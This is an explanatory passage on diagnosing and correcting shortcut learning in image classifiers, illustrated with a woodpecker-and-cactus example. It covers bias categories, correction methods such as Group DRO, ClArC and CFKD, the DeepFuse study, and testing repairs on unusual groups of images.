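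Other developers wanted advice on what to do next. One of the researchers interviewed by Zohra and Johnson wanted a tool that detects a rising test error and suggests a remedy, such as a lower learning rate or more data. But others distrusted tools that try to test, debug and repair a model all at once. One pointed out that the more such a tool does, the more assumptions it depends on, and the sooner one of them will fail. For a biased classifier, the remedy depends on what the model relies on and why, so following an automatic suggestion to collect more data might only add photographs with the same bias, such as more woodpeckers on cacti.

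The object-detection developer in Sun's study imagined a drawing program in which he could mark the features a model had missed and retrain the model on those marks. He doubted that the marks would be easy to get, because the people who draw them need some training and he didn't want to burden engineers with the work. The developer working with over 4,000 classes said he would probably not use a new tool if it took more effort than he already spent finding faults.

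According to Sun and colleagues, all five developers also wanted any correction to preserve accuracy. The developer who worked on pixel-level localisation would care less about better maps if accuracy did not improve with them. The object-detection developer said that putting fairness first had led to more failures in his work, and so less money for his client. The face developer cared less about test scores than about how a model would generalise in the long run, and he was uneasy about judging models without looking at the maps of correct predictions, which he found very difficult to check. But a model that stops using a shortcut such as the cactus may score lower on test images where the shortcut works, so a developer who insists on keeping the score may reject a change that would help.

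## From a suspicious map to a repaired model

Once edits have confirmed that a model relies on the cactus, the developer still has to decide what to change. The right remedy depends on how the model came to rely on the background and whether that reliance will do any harm. The map shows only that the background mattered to the prediction.

| What the developer finds out | What to do |
|---|---|
| Nearly every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker contains a cactus | Add photographs without one |
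| Some photographs labelled "Gila woodpecker" show a cactus that the bird has just left | Correct the labels |
| Some show only a nest hole in a cactus | Create a separate class for nests |
| Nobody can get enough photographs of the bird without a cactus | Change the training objective to penalise reliance on the cactus |
| Where the company will use the model, only Gila woodpeckers perch on cacti, and the model also recognises them on fence posts | Possibly nothing |

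The maps could look the same in all five cases. To tell the cases apart, the developer has to open the training photographs, read the labels and ask where the model will run.

### Faults in the system and inequalities in the world

The decision is harder when the model relies on something like a person's gender. In *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that the right response depends on whether the bias arises in the system or mirrors an inequality in society. Their categories come from Paola Lopez, a mathematician and scholar of science and technology, who developed them using the example of an algorithm at the Austrian public employment service. The algorithm estimated job seekers' chances of finding work, and only those with a chance between 25 and 66 per cent received support.

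Lopez distinguishes three kinds of bias. Technical bias is a mismatch between the data and reality that is unrelated to inequality, as when developers use job-market data from before the pandemic to predict people's chances of finding work after it. Socio-technical bias is a mismatch that results from inequality. The Austrian data, for example, recorded only two genders, although Austrian law recognises others. Societal bias occurs when the data accurately describe an unjust reality, such as women having worse job prospects.

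Fahimi and colleagues apply this to two fictional cases. In the first, a company rejects a job applicant, and the explanation lists her attendance at an all-female college among the three main reasons. They classify this as socio-technical bias because the system learned from CVs in which men were overrepresented. The company can rebalance the CVs, and the applicant may be able to use the explanation in a discrimination claim. In the second, a bank refuses a loan partly because the customer has no real estate loan. Women have historically owned less property, so the lack of a real estate loan acts as a proxy for gender, but it is also a lawful and accurate indicator of whether people repay. Fahimi and colleagues call this societal bias and argue that it requires political action on property ownership, because nobody can fix it within the AI system.

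The cases use SHAP scores for named features, not saliency maps, but the same question comes up with photographs. Suppose 93 per cent of the nurses in a training set are women, and the saliency maps highlight faces. If 75 per cent of the country's nurses are women, the training set exaggerates the imbalance, and the developer can correct it. If the true figure is 93 per cent, the training set accurately reflects an imbalance in the profession, which retraining the model cannot change.

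However, the distinction matters less than it seems to. A model that labels a female doctor a nurse because of her face is wrong about her whether or not the training data match the workforce, and the developer can still train it to use other evidence. Fahimi and colleagues also concede that the distinction is hard to maintain. They write that the hiring system could count as societal bias, since it accurately reflects a labour market dominated by men. They add that finding a societal bias can be a reason not to use a system at all. For a developer, the framework is most useful as a reminder to compare the data with the world before collecting more data. The cactus would count as technical bias, which the framework doesn't cover.

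### What each remedy needs

Most remedies require someone to sort photographs by class and by cue. For the woodpecker and the cactus, this gives four groups: Gila woodpeckers with and without a cactus, and other birds with and without one. The saliency map suggests which cue to sort by. At two seconds per photograph, sorting 1,000 photographs takes about half an hour, and sorting a million takes about 556 hours.

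| Remedy | Labels it needs | Main labour |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or rebalancing data | class, and the cue where it helps to find exceptions | finding woodpeckers without cacti |
| Editing images | class | making the edits and checking that each bird still belongs to its class |
| Retraining the last layer on equal groups | group, for a small set | sorting that set |
| Reweighting groups | group, for all training and validation images | sorting everything |
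| Removing a concept | presence of the cue, for a representative sample | sorting the sample and choosing a layer |
| Explanation-guided training | the region that should or should not matter | drawing or checking outlines |

Adding data is the most direct remedy, and it worked for the model that sorted doctors from nurses. A developer who can't get new photographs can discard some until the groups are equal, but every group then shrinks to the size of the smallest. If only eight photographs show a woodpecker without a cactus, the four groups together keep only 32.

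The balanced set may be too small to train a whole network, so Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer on it. This assumes that the network already detects beaks and plumage but gives the cactus too much weight.

Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO) keeps all the photographs and gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors. Suppose 98 photographs show a woodpecker with a cactus and have an average loss (training error) of 0.05, while two show a woodpecker without one and have a loss of 3. The overall average is only 0.109, so ordinary training may do little to reduce the loss on those two. Group DRO focuses on reducing it. But a large network can do this by memorising the two photographs, so the method also needs strong limits on the network's weights, and training must stop early.

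Another approach is to remove the cactus from the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that a layer computes for each photograph. Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC) first estimates which direction in this list corresponds to the cactus. One way is to subtract the average list for woodpeckers without a cactus from the average for woodpeckers with one. If $v$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, $a$ is the list for a photograph and $z$ is the average list without a cactus, the corrected list is

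$$a'=a-\big(v\cdot(a-z)\big)\,v$$

Suppose a layer has just two numbers, one for the beak and one for the cactus. A photograph has $a=(3,\,4)$, and the average for photographs without a cactus is $z=(3,\,0.2)$. If the estimated direction is $v=(0,\,1)$, the correction gives $(3,\,0.2)$, which removes the cactus signal and keeps the beak signal. If the estimate is off, say $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$, the correction gives about $(1.2,\,1.6)$, which removes more than half of the beak signal and leaves some of the cactus signal. The correction also applies to every class, including any for which a cactus is legitimate evidence.

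A related method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), retrains the model rather than editing the list, adding a penalty for responding to changes along the direction $v$. This can work for cues with no fixed place in the image, such as a colour cast.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) automates image editing. An image generator changes each photograph as little as possible until the model changes its answer, and an expert then judges the result. If the generator has only faded the cactus and the model now answers "hairy woodpecker", the expert says that the bird is still a Gila woodpecker, and the edited photograph goes into the training set with that label. The method doesn't require anyone to sort photographs into groups or know about the cactus beforehand, but the expert has to judge many edited photographs. Judging four edits for each of 1,000 photographs, at five seconds per edit,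 takes about five and a half hours.

### Penalising reliance on marked regions

In explanation-guided training, a person marks the regions that should not matter, and the training objective includes a penalty for relying on them. A simple version is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\sum_i m_i\,a_i^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $a_i$ is the importance the attribution method assigns to region $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if a person has marked the region as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

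Suppose a developer marks the cactus, and training could produce either of two models. One relies on the cactus and gives the right answer a slightly higher probability, while the other relies on the bird. The prediction loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right answer.

| | Relies on the cactus | Relies on the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.90 | 0.80 |
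| Prediction loss | 0.105 | 0.223 |
| Importance of the cactus | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Penalty before weighting | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Total with $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.169 | 0.224 |
| Total with $\lambda=1$ | 0.745 | 0.233 |

Training favours the model with the lower total, which is the cactus model when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the bird model when $\lambda$ is 1. Their totals are equal at a $\lambda$ of about 0.19. A very large $\lambda$ also does damage, because a model that ignores the photograph and gives each of the ten species a probability of 0.1 has a prediction loss of 2.303 and no penalty. Above a $\lambda$ of about 208, that model would have the lowest total of the three.

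The penalty applies to regions, so it can't stop a model from recognising the monk parakeet by its green colour alone, because the green is on the bird. It also misses whatever the attribution method misses. The plain gradient was zero for the invented model that accepts either a cactus or a beak, so a penalty on the gradient would change nothing.

### DeepFuse

After interviewing five developers, Sun and colleagues built DeepFuse to make this kind of training practical. The developer uploads a model and a set of images, and the software computes a Grad-CAM map for each image. An object detector that can recognize 80 kinds of object then lists what the bright areas contain, with the most frequent objects first.

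The developer ticks the objects that are relevant to the task, such as "person" for a model that classifies people by gender. DeepFuse uses these choices to suggest which maps are reasonable, and gives those a green border and the rest a yellow one. It shows wrong predictions on the left and correct ones on the right, so implicit failures are easy to see. The developer can reverse a suggestion for one image or a whole group.

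For each unreasonable map, DeepFuse proposes an outline of the relevant object, which the developer accepts or redraws. It then fine-tunes the model (continues training it from its existing weights), penalizing both wrong predictions and maps that don't match the outlines. It uses a method called RES, which allows for imprecise or incomplete outlines. Fine-tuning takes at least a few hours. Afterwards, the developer can compare the old and new models' maps side by side and see the number of predictions in each category, grouped by whether the prediction is accurate and whether its map is reasonable.

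To test the tool, the researchers took 2,000 photographs of single people from COCO, a public image collection, and planted a bias by putting a green star in the top left corner of 167 of the roughly 500 training photographs of men. In the validation and test sets, of 500 photographs each, they put the star on all the photographs of women and none of those of men. A ResNet-18 trained on the training set was right on 74 per cent of photographs without stars. On the validation set, its accuracy fell to 43.8 per cent, and it misclassified 77.6 per cent of the women.

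Twelve people, six from academia and six from industry, then revised this model over two days. Eight described themselves as experienced, three as intermediate and one as a beginner, though the paper calls them all experienced. On the first day, they reviewed the maps of the validation set and corrected the outlines. The researchers fine-tuned a model for each participant, and the participants evaluated the results on the second day. The baseline was the same starting model, fine-tuned without the participants' outlines.

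| Model | Accuracy on the test set | Overlap of map and person | Reasonable maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.6% | 0.12 | 51.8% |
| Baseline, fine-tuned without outlines | 79.0% | 0.26 | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuned with outlines, average of 12 | 82.95% | 0.39 | 89.55% |

The overlap is the area shared by the map and the person, divided by the total area the two cover. All 12 participants' models beat the baseline on all three measures. But ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 31.4 of the 35.35 points gained in accuracy, and the outlines account for about four points, or about 20 of the 500 test images.

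Participants liked the tool. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well it improved the model at 6.08 on average, and whether adjusting maps could be effective in building future models at 6.42. The average was lower, at 5.5, when they compared its ability to improve a model with that of their current practice, and two people who preferred their own methods gave it a 2. It scored 76.88 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where 68 is average. Half of the participants worried that judging the right region is subjective, and five doubted that the process would work for much larger collections.

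### What the DeepFuse study leaves open

The test set makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret. The star marked men in the original training photographs and women in the test photographs, which is a good way to expose the starting model's reliance on the star. But the participants drew their outlines on the validation set, where the star also marked women. A model fine-tuned on those images could score 100 per cent on the test set just by reversing the shortcut and learning that a star means "woman".

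This problem may favour the baseline more, since the outlines discouraged use of the star and nothing discouraged the baseline from using it. The outlines' advantage on ordinary photographs could therefore be larger than four points. Testing the revised models on photographs without stars would settle this, but the paper reports that result only for the starting model.

The significance test is also weaker than it looks. The researchers report p < 0.00001 from comparing 12 baseline results with 12 participants' results, but according to their chart's caption, only the participants' figure is an average of 12 models. If there was just one baseline model, repeating its score 12 times adds no information. A single baseline would come last among 13 models by chance about 8 per cent of the time, even if outlines made no difference.

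The researchers chose not to run a controlled experiment. No group revised the model with its own methods, so the study can't show that DeepFuse beats what developers already do. The researchers also didn't test a model that used the software's suggested outlines without a person checking them, so it's unclear how much the participants' judgement contributed. The photographs came from the collection that defines the detector's 80 objects, so the suggestions would probably be worse on a company's own images. Green stars and cacti aren't among the 80, so neither would appear in the list, although the software could still detect that a map missed the person or the bird.

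### Correction methods on scarce data

DeepFuse tested one remedy on one bias. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five remedies: DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD. They did not test penalties on marked regions, and the closest method they tested was RR-ClArC.

They made the task deliberately hard. Most of their datasets had only 800 training and 200 validation images. In the "symmetric" versions, 98 per cent of one class had the cue and 98 per cent of the other lacked it, which left eight training images and two validation images as exceptions in each class. In the "asymmetric" versions, the cue appeared in half of one class and 2 per cent of the other. The cues were the brightness of the background behind a coloured square, the opacity of a watermark on smiling faces, the gender of people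 with blond hair, and the colour cast of two hospitals' tissue images. A ninth dataset, of ovarian follicles, had a natural bias because size correlated with maturity. The models were ResNet-18s.

The uncorrected models had excellent validation accuracy, the usual measure. On the symmetric hospital images, for instance, it was 99 per cent, but accuracy fell to 55.3 per cent on a test set with equal groups, hardly better than guessing. The table averages the results over all nine datasets, with the true groups supplied to the methods that need them.

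| Method | Average accuracy across groups | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 65% | 22% |
| DFR | 69% | 36% |
| Group DRO | 71% | 48% |
| P-ClArC | 75% | 48% |
| RR-ClArC | 79% | 61% |
| CFKD | 84% | 63% |

CFKD had the best average accuracy on six of the nine datasets. It was the only method that clearly improved the models that relied on gender, a cue made up of many smaller ones such as hairstyle, beard and make-up. But on the asymmetric hospital images, it left average accuracy unchanged at 75.4 per cent and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. DFR, the weakest method overall, had the best average accuracy on those images. P-ClArC was the only method that raised both average and worst-group accuracy on all nine datasets, though its gains were usually smaller than CFKD's.

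The comparison favours CFKD. Bender helped to develop it, and the study replaced the human expert with a model trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information that the other methods didn't have. DFR works best with images that the model has not seen, but here it had to reuse training images, usually just 32. The model often classified all 32 correctly before the correction began, so DFR had almost no error to learn from. Delzer and Bender acknowledge this handicap, which they accepted so that every method would start from the same model and data.

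The table's results also depend on somebody having sorted the images. To test what happens when nobody has, the researchers used SpRAy, the method that grouped the maps of horse photographs and uncovered the photographer's tag. Even after a lot of tuning, it gave usable groups for only five of the nine datasets. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers had to pick out the groups by eye from plots. In the watermark dataset, SpRAy's labels put 30 images in the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only 20 per cent of them had one. In other cases, it grouped images by a black bar or the background colour, which were real patterns but not the ones the researchers had planted.

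Bad labels can make a correction harmful. With SpRAy's groups, RR-ClArC lowered average accuracy on the follicles from 72.5 to 68.8 per cent, whereas with the true groups it raised it to 79.8. Yet on the symmetric squares, where SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect, RR-ClArC did seven points better with them than with the true ones. The labels can hardly explain that difference. The researchers suspect the validation sets, since accuracy on a group of two images can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, which is a poor basis for choosing settings.

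These results are a good reason for a developer who has few examples that break the usual pattern to collect more before trying anything elaborate. Twenty more photos of woodpeckers on fence posts, for example, would help with training and make it easier to tell whether a correction had worked.

### Testing whether a repair worked

Recomputing the maps after a repair is worthwhile, but it can't establish that the repair worked. If a doctor-and-nurse model's maps used to be bright on faces and are now bright on stethoscopes, that suggests the model has stopped using gender. A developer can measure the change by comparing the share of each map's brightness that falls on the face before and after the repair.

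Explanation-guided training is the clearest case, because the training adjusts the maps directly. A penalty on bright cacti will produce maps with darker cacti, but the model may still rely on cacti, as with the model that accepts either a cactus or a beak. Fahimi and colleagues cite research showing that people can manipulate explanations to make a system look fairer than it is.

Delzer and Bender point out that maps can also look sound just because the photographs the developer opens lack the misleading cue. Conversely, a map may still highlight a conspicuous cactus after a successful repair, which could lead the developer to think the repair failed.

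A better test is to measure accuracy on photographs where the usual context is missing or reversed, in this case woodpeckers without cacti and other birds with them. Here are invented results for a model before and after a repair.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gila woodpeckers with a cactus | 98% | 92% |
| Gila woodpeckers without a cactus | 40% | 85% |
| Other birds with a cactus | 35% | 86% |
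| Other birds without a cactus | 97% | 95% |
| Average of the four groups | 67.5% | 89.5% |
| Ordinary test set, 98% usual context | 96.3% | 93.3% |

The repair has clearly worked, but accuracy on the ordinary test set has fallen by three points, so a developer who looked only at that figure would reject it. The developer needs to check all four groups, because a model that had learned the reverse rule, that a cactus means some other bird, would do well on the middle two rows and badly on the other two.

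The context also has to be unusual compared with all the images the model has learned from, including those used for the repair. The DeepFuse test set met this condition for the starting model but apparently not for the revised ones. The developer should therefore set some exceptions aside at the start and not use them for fine-tuning or choosing settings.

The developer also needs enough of these exceptions. If a model gets both of two photographs right, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for its accuracy on that group runs from 34 to 100 per cent. With 85 right out of 100, it runs from about 77 to 91 per cent. If real exceptions are scarce, the developer can make some by painting out cacti or pasting them beside other birds, as long as the edits differ from any used in training, since the model may have learned to recognise those.

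A model that passes the test may now rely on another shortcut, such as the sand under the cactus. If the test photographs of woodpeckers on fence posts also show sand, accuracy will not reveal this. If a new saliency map is now bright on the sand, the developer can edit the sand next and test again.
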